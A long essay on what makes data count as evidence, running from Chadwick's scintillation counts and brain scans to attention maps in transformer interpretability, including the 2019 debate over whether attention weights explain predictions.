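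Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick went to Vienna to examine the discrepancy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked the assistants to watch the screen as usual and, without telling them, switched the equipment between its normal state and one in which no particles could reach the screen. This tested their counts, whereas a count of his own would only have added one more observer to the dispute. The assistants reported flashes at close to the same rate in both states, and both laboratories then agreed to reject the Vienna data.

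Bayes' rule can represent all of this. Let H be the hypothesis that bombarded silicon emits charged particles, and let E be the sentence "the assistants reported flashes from silicon". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that H starts with a probability of 0.5 and that E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true. A physicist who trusts the assistants might give E a probability of only 0.1 if H is false. Then

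P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

After Chadwick's visit, the physicist has to raise the 0.1 to about 0.85, because the assistants report flashes whether or not any particles arrive. The same calculation now gives 0.51, so the reports are nearly worthless as evidence.

The wording of E, the hypothesis and the logical form of the argument are all unchanged. Only one number has changed, and Chadwick learned about it by manipulating the equipment. A defender of the inferential view can correctly reply that his result is itself a sentence and that Bayes' rule shows how much it matters, so the inferential view does explain part of the case. But the rule only determines how far to revise an opinion once the probabilities are given, so it could not have revealed that the Vienna reports were bad evidence.

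The assistants might have been tired, or might have seen what they expected to see. Chadwick's test measured the combined effect of all such causes, including any that nobody had thought of. A reconstruction that listed each possible disturbance as a separate premise could go on indefinitely. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, for example, the readings shook whenever A. V. Hill walked heavily up or down the stairs outside. Katz could recognise that disturbance when it happened, but few people would have listed it beforehand.

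Psychologists met a similar problem more recently. *Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) describes a 1996 experiment in which people who had built sentences from words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida", walked out of the laboratory more slowly than people who had worked with other words. In 2012, a group led by Stéphane Doyen repeated the experiment with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and with experimenters who did not know its aim, and the effect did not appear. Doyen's group suggested that it had occurred only when the experimenters knew which participants had seen which words.

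### A brain scan

Many more steps separate a brain scan from the neural activity it records. In functional magnetic resonance imaging, brief magnetic pulses cause protons in the blood and other tissue to emit radio signals. Signals from oxygen-rich blood fade at a different rate from those from blood with less oxygen, and algorithms use this difference to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries in each small region. Blood just downstream from active neurons carries noticeably more oxygen than blood near resting ones, so researchers can then estimate neural activity. A computer assigns each level of activity a colour.

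The finished picture is easy to put into sentences. The computer coloured it from a table of numbers, and each entry translates into a claim about one region. The assumptions behind each step can also be stated, as premises about protons, oxygen and blood flow. The objection that some data cannot take the form of sentences is therefore weak here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that researchers learn about the brain from a scan mainly because of a suitable causal connection between the brain and the data, and because of what later processing does to the data. A well-formed argument alone would not make the scan trustworthy. If blood oxygen rose just as much around resting neurons, the scan and every sentence describing it would stay the same, but the scan would no longer be evidence of neural activity.

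A causal connection between data and a phenomenon is not enough to make the data reliable. Woodward counts data as reliable when they would have been different had the phenomenon been different. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros object that two procedures can both pass this test and still contradict each other. For example, an accurate thermometer and one that always reads five degrees too high both respond to every change in temperature. To decide which is right, someone has to know what each instrument is supposed to do at each step and whether it does it.

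### One row of attention weights

The invented row, in which a head in GPT-2 small puts 0.550 of its weight from the final "to" on "Mary" and 0.074 on each "John", is easy to state in sentences. The input has fourteen tokens and no weight goes to later positions, so each head produces 105 weights and the model's 144 heads produce 15,120. Someone could write one sentence for each weight, which would be less convenient but would lose no information. Interpretability records therefore support this part of Votsis's reply about as well as any data could.

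A row of an attention map is poor evidence that a head copies names, even though it contains the exact weights the head used. It seems to meet the causal view's standard, since there is no measurement error. If the worth of evidence depended only on how accurately an instrument registers its target, the row would be some of the best evidence in science. Bogen and Woodward can explain why it isn't, because they were concerned with how people *use* data to detect phenomena as well as with how the data arise. Here, the errors enter when a researcher chooses a head and a prompt and draws a conclusion.

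Suppose that 3 of the 144 heads copy names and always put more than half of their weight on the right name, while each of the other 141 puts that much weight on it in one prompt in twenty (again, the rates are invented). On a single prompt, the 3 copying heads and about 7 others will then put more than half of their weight on the right name. A researcher who looks through all 144 maps and picks one of these ten heads at random has a 30% chance of picking one that copies names.

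Now suppose a second researcher had already singled out one head through an intervention and, before looking at its map, gave it an even chance of copying names. If the head puts more than half of its weight on the right name, the probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%. Both researchers could publish the same picture with the same number in it, but the probability is 30% for the first and 95% for the second because they selected the head in different ways.

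A defender of the inferential view can get the right answer by adding the premise "the researcher looked at all 144 heads first". But nobody could discover that premise by studying the row or the logic of "the weight on 'Mary' is 0.550".

The inferential view does better at explaining how researchers choose the next experiment. The row is consistent with the head responding either to the first name in the sentence or to the name that occurs once, and the row's causal history favours neither hypothesis. To find a prompt that separates them, a researcher has to work out what each one implies. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first-name hypothesis implies a high weight on "John" and the other a high weight on "Mary". Working out these implications and using them to choose a prompt is the kind of reasoning between sentences that Hempel and Schlick had in mind.

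The first sentence used to record a result also matters, because people who interpret the result differently need to be able to agree on it. Antoine Lavoisier and Joseph Priestley used the same test on samples of gas, adding another gas over water and noting how far the water level moved. Priestley thought the result showed how much phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, the sample contained. Lavoisier came to think it showed how much oxygen the sample contained. They still reported the same water levels, so they shared evidence despite their disagreement. In the same way, researchers who disagree about what attention weights explain can agree on a weight of 0.550, provided that nobody has already recorded it as "the head looks for Mary".

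### Boyd's enriched evidence

If a record's worth depends on its history, we can count that history as part of the evidence, as Boyd proposes in *Evidence Enriched*. Boyd defines a line of evidence as the sequence of results from the first records to the final figure that scientists compare with a theory. It becomes an *enriched* line of evidence when it comes with two kinds of metadata, without which, Boyd writes, results are "just free-floating". Provenance metadata describe how people collected the data, such as who took a sample of volcanic rock, where, when and in what weather. Workflow metadata describe how people processed the data, such as the formula that converts quantities of isotopes into an age and the assumption that no argon from elsewhere got into the rock.

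One advantage of Boyd's view is that results which seem to contradict each other can both remain in the body of evidence, because each is conditional on the assumptions that went into it. Edwin Hubble's early estimate of how fast the universe expands was about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years), while a figure from the Planck satellite is 67.8. The bare numbers conflict, but two conditional claims that start from different assumptions can both be true. The same applies to an attention head whose average weight on the correct name is 0.35 on one set of prompts and 0.55 on another.

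Metadata can also show that a null result means little. The physicists who planned one of the searches for weak neutral currents at first intended to record an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Neutral currents produce no muon, so the experiment would have missed them even if they were common. The physicists noticed this in time and changed the design. Boyd argues that if they hadn't, the results would still have been good evidence, but only when combined with the fact that the experiment required a muon, and the combination would have been compatible with neutral currents. Similarly, a study of a name-copying head that keeps only the prompts GPT-2 small completes correctly cannot show what the head does when the model fails.

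Old records can become useful again in the same way. Chinese astronomers recorded "guest stars", "bushy stars" and "sweeping stars", which do not match the modern categories "comet" and "supernova". Historians who understood how the astronomers used these terms have dated the disappearance of the 1054 supernova from view to 6 April 1056. Boyd concedes that records cannot always be recovered this way, because the metadata sometimes show that nothing usable remains.

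One could object that Boyd is attacking a position nobody holds. If evidence is what a person knows, as Williamson argues, then a careful physicist's evidence already includes how the instrument works, and no one ever thought a bare "67.8" was evidence. This objection is fair for the individual physicist but weaker for a published figure, whose readers know only what comes with it.

Boyd's proposal also reduces the distance between the inferential and causal views. Metadata are mostly sentences, but sentences about causes. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros develop the idea by treating a line of evidence as a chain of causal steps that ends in a proposition, and only that proposition stands in an inferential relation to the hypothesis. For each step i, the metadata specify a mapping from one stage to the next,

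fᵢ : Xᵢ → Xᵢ₊₁

and the evidence is sound only if the physical process at that step really carries out fᵢ. They describe a case in which it did not. Joseph Weber, who claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves with a suspended aluminium bar, later compared his recordings with those from a bar at another university and found strikingly many simultaneous spikes. The two laboratories had used different time zone settings, so the recordings that he took to be simultaneous were four hours apart.

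A similar mistake can happen with an attention map. Some software adds a marker in front of the text before it runs the model, which moves every word one column to the right. A researcher who doesn't know this may read the second column as the weight on "Mary" when it is the weight on "When". The researcher's claim about "Mary" would then be false even though every number in the map is accurate.

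Applied to interpretability, Boyd's proposal would require a published result to come with at least the following.

| Information | For the claim that a head copies names |
|---|---|
| The model | The exact parameters, the way the software splits text into tokens, and any marker it adds |
| The prompts | All of them, how the researchers chose them, and which ones they dropped and why |
| The search | The layer and head, and how many other heads the researchers looked at first |
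| Intermediate records | The full tables of weights, before anyone averaged or plotted them |
| The processing | Each step from table to figure, and what it is meant to preserve |
| Any intervention | The source sentence, the direction of copying and the unit of measurement |
| The error rate | How often the same procedure gives the same finding when the claim is false, for example on a network with random weights |
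| The wording | The rule that takes a number to a phrase, such as the weight that counts as "attending to" a name |

Much of this is easier to provide for a neural network than for a rock or a supernova. Anyone who has the parameters, the prompts and the code can regenerate the tables and try a different analysis. But rerunning the code will not recover the prompts and heads that the researchers looked at and left out. In 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron, wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop. He then calculated the charge it implied, found that it did not match the others and wrote "Won't work". He published neither the drop nor a reason for leaving it out, and it is known only from his notebook.

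The error rate takes the most work to obtain, because no log of the original experiment contains it. Chadwick had to travel to Vienna and run the experiment again with the particles blocked. For the name-copying head, researchers would have to apply the same procedure to heads they have independent reason to think don't copy names, and count how often it classifies them as name-copying.

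## Transcribing, summarising and interpreting a record

A researcher can transcribe, summarise or interpret a record. A transcription gives every value. A summary gives some of the values, or a figure calculated from them. An interpretation is a claim about the model. In a paper, all three can look like plain descriptions of a result, so readers can easily mistake one for another.

### Two tables with the same summary

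Suppose an attention head produces these (invented) weights for "The dog over there barked", with one token per word. Each row shows how one word's attention is spread over the sentence.

| From | The | dog | over | there | barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| over | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| there | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
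| barked | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A transcription consists of 25 statements, such as "the weight from 'barked' to 'dog' is 0.70". Anyone who has all 25 can rebuild the table, so the transcription loses no information.

An obvious summary is "the last word puts 0.7 of its weight on the second". That is also true of a quite different table:

| From | The | dog | over | there | barked |
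|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| over | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| there | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| barked | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In the first table, "barked" is the only later word that puts much weight on "dog", while in the second every later word does. Someone who has only the summary can't tell which table it came from. If weights come in steps of 0.01, there are 101 possible versions of the second row, 5,151 of the third and 176,851 of the fourth, and 5,456 ways to divide the remaining 0.30 in the last row. Multiplying these gives about 500 trillion tables that fit the summary.

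"The head finds the subject" is an interpretation. Part of it follows from the table and some English grammar: 0.70 of the last word's weight is on "dog", which is the subject of this sentence. The table alone doesn't show that "dog" is the subject. *Parsing pictures* (Meynell, 2013) makes a similar point about diagrams: the same Venn diagram can represent "some cats are black" or the presence of a butter knife in Wyoming, depending on its labels.

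The word "finds" makes the claim broader, because it covers other sentences too. The same table could come from a head that always links a verb to its subject, or from one that always links the fifth word to the second. Given "Then the old dog barked", the first head would favour "dog" and the other would favour "the".

A transcription therefore follows from its record, and the record can be recovered from it. A summary also follows from the record but is not enough to recover it. An interpretation does not follow from the record, even with the grammar added.

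Losing content can be useful. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, describes a speedometer that can show 100 speeds, connected to a device that plays one of four tones to tell a learner driver which gear to use. If all the speeds are equally likely, a reading carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. The tone for third gear covers the 25 speeds from 25 to 49 miles per hour, so it carries only 2 bits. It omits the exact speed but classifies it by gear. By the same arithmetic, if all tables with values in steps of 0.01 were equally likely, the first attention table would carry about 59 bits and its summary about 10.

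The tone, like a summary, conveys only what follows from the reading. The statement "The head finds the subject" also leaves out most of the table, but it adds a claim about sentences the table does not cover.

### A vector of 4,096 numbers

In some language models each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A transcription might begin "entry 1 is 0.013, entry 2 is −0.482", and at one entry per second it would take over an hour to read aloud. The transcription would be complete, but a listener would learn nothing from it about what the model was doing. If someone shuffled the entries first, the listener would not notice, even though the shuffling would greatly change what the model's later layers computed.

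A vast number of different activations fit a short summary such as "the largest entry is number 2,071". The interpretation "the model has registered that a dog barked" is easy to understand, but it does not follow from the activation's 4,096 numbers alone.

Dretske compares a child looking at daffodils with a nearsighted teacher. The child may be getting more visual information from the flowers than the teacher, but only the teacher knows they are daffodils. The child needs a way to extract the relevant part of the information, and a magnifying glass would not provide one. Likewise, recording an activation to more decimal places would not help someone who doesn't know how to interpret it.

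### Completeness and readability

These examples suggest that a restatement about the model goes beyond the record. For the 4,096 numbers, a complete restatement is also useless to people and a readable one leaves things out, but neither is true of every record. Most people can read a table of 25 weights, and if a head's table has 1.00 all along the diagonal, "every word puts all of its weight on itself" is both short and complete.

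The main question is whether the record has a short, exact description. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for something close to one, but the resulting descriptions are approximate, and saying what each feature means is already an interpretation.

Whether "the head finds the subject" goes beyond the record depends partly on how many records there are. If it means only that the head puts most of each verb's attention weight on its subject, it would follow from the attention tables for every possible sentence, together with a grammatical analysis of each. Collecting all those tables is impossible in practice, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token inputs. If the claim is about what the head is for, or what later layers do with its output, even a complete set of tables would not imply it.

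Sentences can state every attention weight and every number in an activation, so the limits of language are not the main problem. But people cannot make sense of such a long list. Getting from a record to an interpretation is a separate problem, and better wording would not solve it because it requires more experiments.

### Do pictures contain more than sentences can state?

Interpretability researchers often publish pictures instead of numbers, and some philosophers think pictures have graded content that sentences can only sample. Dretske contrasts the statement "The cup has coffee in it" with a photograph of the cup. He says the statement carries its information in digital form, because it gives no further detail about the cup. The photograph can't show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and the cup's shape, so it carries the same information in analog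 form. Similarly, a sentence can state that two things differ in size, while a picture of them has to show which is larger. Dretske still allows that an enormously complex sentence could express everything in a picture.

Kitcher and Varzi (2000), in *Some Pictures Are Worth 2ℵ0 Sentences*, make the stronger claim that an outline map of Manhattan yields 2ℵ0 true statements, as many as there are real numbers and more than there are whole numbers. They treat the outline as a continuous line, so there are that many ways to pick out two short stretches of it. For each pair, the map yields a statement that one piece of shoreline lies in a certain direction from the other, within a margin of error φ. They argue that the number of true statements is the same even if a printed map consists of finitely many dots, because φ can still take any value in a continuous range.

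Laura Perini disagrees in her encyclopedia entry *Visual Representation*, pointing out that a single complicated expression describing the line could translate the map just as well. This seems right, at least for records made of numbers. A single statement that a weight is exactly 0.70 implies that it is above 0.69, above 0.699 and so on without end, so counting sentences is a poor way to measure how much a record contains.

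Perini holds that pictures can be true or false without first being turned into sentences. *The Truth in Pictures* (Perini, 2005) argues that scientists use figures as parts of arguments, and that the parts of an argument must be capable of truth. According to Downes (2012), in *How Much Work Do Scientific Images Do?*, Perini counts an electron micrograph as true if and only if its shape is a geometric projection of the sample's shape. By the same standard, an attention map is true if the colour of every cell matches the head's weight for that pair of words, and false if, for example, the column labels have slipped by one place.

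A rival view is that diagrams are more like scientific models, which can make statements true or false but are not true or false themselves. Perini (2012), in *Truth-bearers or Truth-makers?*, argues that the main case study offered for this view does not support it. Both descriptions are useful for attention, because the published map can be true or false and the attention weights in the computer's memory make it so. But even a completely accurate map describes only those weights, so the claim "the head finds the subject" could still be false.

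Meynell objects that Perini's main method requires someone to state in language what each figure represents. This works for diagrams built from distinct characters, but the grey tones of a micrograph vary continuously and nobody can measure them with complete precision. The method is therefore harder to apply to the images most like ordinary pictures. Meynell also doubts that figures need to be true to be useful, since similarity in the relevant respects may be enough.

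The first objection mostly doesn't apply to attention maps, because their colours come from a table of numbers, which is easy to state and more exact than the picture. The coloured map itself does resemble a micrograph, since few readers could tell a weight of 0.70 from one of 0.68 by its shade.

Pictures can still do things for readers that sentences can't. *Visual Representations and Confirmation* (2005), also by Perini, argues that translating a figure into language does not explain how the figure supports a conclusion. *Visual Representation* applies this even to tables of numbers. Readers can reach the same conclusion from a table or a list of the same data, but they reason differently, because the table's layout makes relations among the values easy to see. In the second attention table above, for instance, readers can see the column of 0.70s at once, but they would have to piece it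 together from 25 sentences in a random order.

Perini also describes a printed list of the coordinates of the atoms in a large molecule. The list contains the same information as a diagram, and people can understand each entry, but they can't work out the molecule's shape from it. Activations pose much the same problem, but unlike a molecule's three-dimensional shape, 4,096 dimensions can't be drawn on a flat page without leaving out most of the relations between them.

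Pictures also make it easy to overlook how much inference separates them from their subjects. Downes discusses the philosopher Adina Roskies, who argues that people wrongly treat brain scans as photographs of the brain. Roskies ranks images by this "inferential distance". A brain scan is much further from the brain than a snapshot of a bird is from the bird, because the scan has been through so much processing. The inferential distance of an attention map depends on what someone uses it to show. It is very close to the head's attention weights but far from what the head does, and a reader can miss the step from one to the other because the picture doesn't mark it.

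### New words for a model's concepts

A model may also have learned something people have no word for. Perini thinks pictures have an advantage in such cases. Someone who can read micrographs can understand one that shows a structure nobody has seen before, and scientists can name the structure afterwards. But nobody can understand an unfamiliar word just by looking at it.

Some AI researchers have suggested coining words for such concepts. Joshi and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues (2023) and Hewitt and colleagues (2025) for the idea that studying a model may reveal structure that human vocabulary does not cover. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, and Joshi and colleagues see remarkable evidence that the concepts found there can improve grandmasters' play. This suggests that people can learn from a model's concepts, at least in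 chess, where they can test an idea by seeing whether it wins games.

Suppose researchers find a direction v in a model's activations and call an activation "glorp" when its dot product with v is above 2. Anyone with the numbers can then check the summary "this activation is glorp". A made-up word also avoids misleading associations. In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, for example, the label "cryptographic keys" suggested a story about the wrong sort of key.

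But the definition of "glorp" doesn't explain what the direction responds to. Researchers would have to explain that with examples, and any set of examples fits several meanings. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to meeting speakers of an unknown language, whose word for "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical. Whether researchers could decide between meanings also depends on which tests they can run. A magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. A new word can stop readers from assuming too much, but researchers still need just as many experiments to find out what the model has learned.

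### Schemes for separating records from interpretations

AI researchers have proposed several rules for keeping records and interpretations apart. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, split every explanation into two parts. For a model M with input x and prediction ŷ, an extractor ξ produces the evidence e, such as a set of attention weights, and an interpretation g turns that evidence into an explanation E:

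e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

The same weights give different explanations under different choices of g. Rizzo and colleagues treat g as a hypothesis, which should be testable and have clear independent and dependent variables. For "the head finds the subject", these could be the subject's position and the verb's attention weight on it. The word "finds" is also a mild example of the human tendency to explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions, which they warn can make an interpretation convincing without making it accurate.

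In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) use the word "evidence" differently. They call the observation itself a trace, and reserve "evidence" for the justified relation between a trace and a proposition. An analyst must state this relation explicitly, for example as "supports", "compatible with" or "non-discriminating". The first attention table above is non-discriminating because it fits both a head that favours subjects and one that favours the second word. When the observations can't settle a question, the analyst should report it as undetermined and propose an observation for which the hypotheses predict different results, such as the weights for "Then the old dog barked". Raynal and colleagues also point out that many measurements from one procedure are not independent evidence. Their paper is conceptual, and proposes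 a benchmark for the scheme but reports no results.

Joshi and colleagues have the most demanding scheme. They want papers to state an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. If that quantity concerns the effect of a change, the intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to measure it. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish.

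| Scheme | What a paper has to state | For "the head finds the subject" |
|---|---|---|
| Rizzo and colleagues | The evidence, and a testable interpretation with its variables | The weights, and the prediction that they follow the subject when it moves |
| Raynal and colleagues | How the trace bears on each live hypothesis, and what would separate them | One table is non-discriminating, and a sentence with a later subject would help |
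| Joshi and colleagues | Estimand, intervention class and equivalence class | The verb's average weight on its subject over a stated set of sentences, any manipulations the claim requires, and the rival accounts that remain |

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing how strongly each claim was worded with the strength of the method behind it. They used three levels, from lowest to highest: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Looking at attention weights supports only claims of association. The study put verbs such as "performs", "encodes" and "represents" at the highest level, so claiming "this head performs X" from attention weights alone goes two levels beyond the evidence.

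By this measure, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the wording. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could take the wording, and that the findings may be sound.

The exact percentage is not very reliable, because language models did the labelling. When the model that had produced the main labels repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the percentage fell to 41.9%. Seven models given the same written instructions all agreed on the strength of the wording for only 34.4% of the claims, and on the strength of the method for 69.9%.

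## Attention maps and claims of importance

Researchers most often use an attention map to show which words mattered to a model's answer. If a head puts a high weight from word i on word j, they infer that word j mattered to the output. In the running example, a head puts 0.550 of its weight from the final "to" on the earlier "Mary", and a reader concludes that this is why the model answered "Mary".

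The conclusion does not follow from the weight without three further premises:

1. The activation at word j's position still carries information about word j.
2. The weight reflects how much the head passes on from that position.
3. The output depends on what the head passes on.

The second premise can fail inside a single head. What the head adds to position i from position j is

A_ij v_j W_O

where v_j is the value vector at position j and W_O is the head's last matrix. The map shows only A_ij. Suppose that v_j W_O has length 0.2 at "Mary" and length 4 at each "John" (invented values). "Mary" then contributes a vector of length 0.550 × 0.2, or 0.11, while each "John" contributes one of length 0.074 × 4, or about 0.30. On the map, "Mary" still has more than seven times the weight of either "John".

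### The 2019 dispute

The argument over these premises began with models older than GPT-2. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and produces a hidden state h_t at each word, which can reflect every word it has read so far. The usual version reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states with weights α_t, and an output layer with parameters θ turns the average into a prediction:

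ŷ = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t)

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this with two other rankings. One used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and the other used how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged about 0.4 between attention and gradients on short movie-review sentences, 0.37 on longer reviews, and only 0.08 to 0.13 on newsgroup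 posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same three datasets.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the model gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive. Weights that highlighted "was" instead produced the same score, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

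This can happen because the weights affect the prediction only through the weighted average of the numbers θ · h_t. If those numbers are −4.5, −4.6, −4.7 and −4.6 for four words (invented values), every possible set of weights gives an average between −4.7 and −4.5, and therefore a score between 0.009 and 0.011. In such a case, the recurrent network has already encoded nearly the same prediction at every position, including that of "was". The exceptions fit this account. Changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records in which a few words reveal that a patient has diabetes.

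Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever those inputs contain. They took trained classifiers that sorted reviews by rating or questions by topic, set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In one group of models, the last attention layer weighs whole sentences, typically ten or fewer. Zeroing the highest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither changed the decision.

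The experimenters then removed items in order of attention, highest first, until the decision changed, and did the same with a ranking by gradients. In every model with an encoder, the documents where removal by gradient changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where removal by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models that weighed hundreds of individual words, the experimenters often had to remove a large share of them to change the decision.

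The type of encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions changed much earlier when the encoder could combine a word only with its two neighbours on either side, and earlier still with no encoder at all. In models with no encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. Both 2019 studies therefore suggest that much of the problem comes from the first premise. People read the weights as if they applied to words, but they apply to hidden states.

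### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without changing the rest of the network, whereas a real network computes its weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. An average review in one dataset has 179 words, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights could reproduce the single number the experimenters had to match, even if no trained model would produce them.

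Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a fair alternative had to come from a whole model that behaves consistently across a dataset. They trained such rivals with the loss

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the original model's, the second rewards attention weights that differ from the original's, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. On the longer movie reviews, one rival model classified as well as the original, and its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. Its attention weights differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So fair alternatives exist, but they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found.

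They also tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation, and imposed a fixed set of weights on it. The table gives its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Imposed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
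| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did much worse with the rival's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. These results are good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary. However, weights can help a second classifier because they pick out words that are informative about the topic, whether or not the first model's prediction depended on those words.

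As another check, they trained models with equal attention weights for every word. Performance barely fell on two news datasets (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), and they excluded both from the debate, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That is reasonable for a test of attention at its best, but a published attention map from a model trained on either dataset doesn't show readers that the model would have done almost as well with equal weights.

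They argue that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be *the* explanation. If someone pays for lunch with a banknote, the note paid for it even if coins would also have worked. Similarly, the model used the weights it computed, even if other weights would have given the same answer. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. They concede that the existence of alternative weights should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful explanation.

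Later work also questioned their rival models, which were trained to make the same predictions with different attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that requiring a rival to match the original's prediction on every text, mistakes included, severely limits which rivals training can find. It adds that nobody can tell whether very different weights are a trick or a second legitimate explanation without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering and sentence inference. Attention weights may therefore have been easy to replace partly because the classification tasks were simple.

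The two sides disagreed more about the meaning of "explanation" than about the facts. "The model gave 'waste' a high weight when it computed this prediction" is true, even if other weights would produce the same prediction. "The model called the review negative because of 'waste'" implies that the prediction would have been different without the word, and the quickest way to test that is to delete the word and run the model again.

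### Mixing across positions

The first premise is harder to defend for transformers, because they have no separate encoder and attention itself mixes information between positions. By the middle of the network, the activation at "store" may contain a good deal of information about "Mary". Suppose that in the first layer "store" puts 0.6 of its weight on "Mary", and that in the second layer the final "to" puts 0.5 on "store" and 0.1 on "Mary" (invented values). If weights measured the amount passed on, "Mary" would contribute 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, through "store", three times its direct contribution. The second layer's map would still show "store" as the important word.

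Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying the attention tables of successive layers, much as in the example. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, notes that rollout assumes the weights represent proportional mixing. Rollout thus addresses the first premise by assuming the second. It also leaves out the MLPs.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (January 2026) reported a failed attempt to replicate two standard ways of interpreting language models. They wanted to learn how models represent abstraction, for example whether some attention head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". They collected attention maps from every layer and head, then checked whether each position still represented its original word. By the middle layers, a position's activation was substantially less similar to its original word vector. They also shuffled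 the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, but the maps still looked linguistically structured.

The second finding is more damaging because it makes a sensible-looking map weak evidence that the model is tracking a relation between words. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either finding, so the strength of the effects is unclear. The drop in similarity is also ambiguous, because a model could keep a word's identity but store it in a different direction, and the activation would then look unlike the original vector. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, as temporarily losing the identity of each token in early layers and reconstructing it in the last ones. The first premise may therefore hold in some layers and fail in others, so researchers have to check it for the layer whose map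 they publish.

The other half of the replication concerned word embeddings, the vectors a model starts from before any attention. Researchers train a second model to predict human descriptions of a concept from its embedding, and treat success as evidence that the embedding contains that knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled descriptions scored nearly as well as real ones, but in their results the real descriptions scored more than twice as high, with 0.25 against 0.10 on one dataset and 0.74 against 0.30 on another. Better support for their doubts is that the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 when they replaced each concept's correct category with a random one and left its other properties alone. A high overall score therefore does not show that the embeddings contain the right categories.

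### Attention sinks

A head's weights must add up to one even when no earlier word is useful to it. In that case, many trained heads put most of their weight on a token with little relevance to the text, often the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. If the value vector at the sink is close to zero, a weight of 0.9 there adds almost nothing to the head's output. Sinks are therefore a common case where the second premise fails, and they can take up most of a map.

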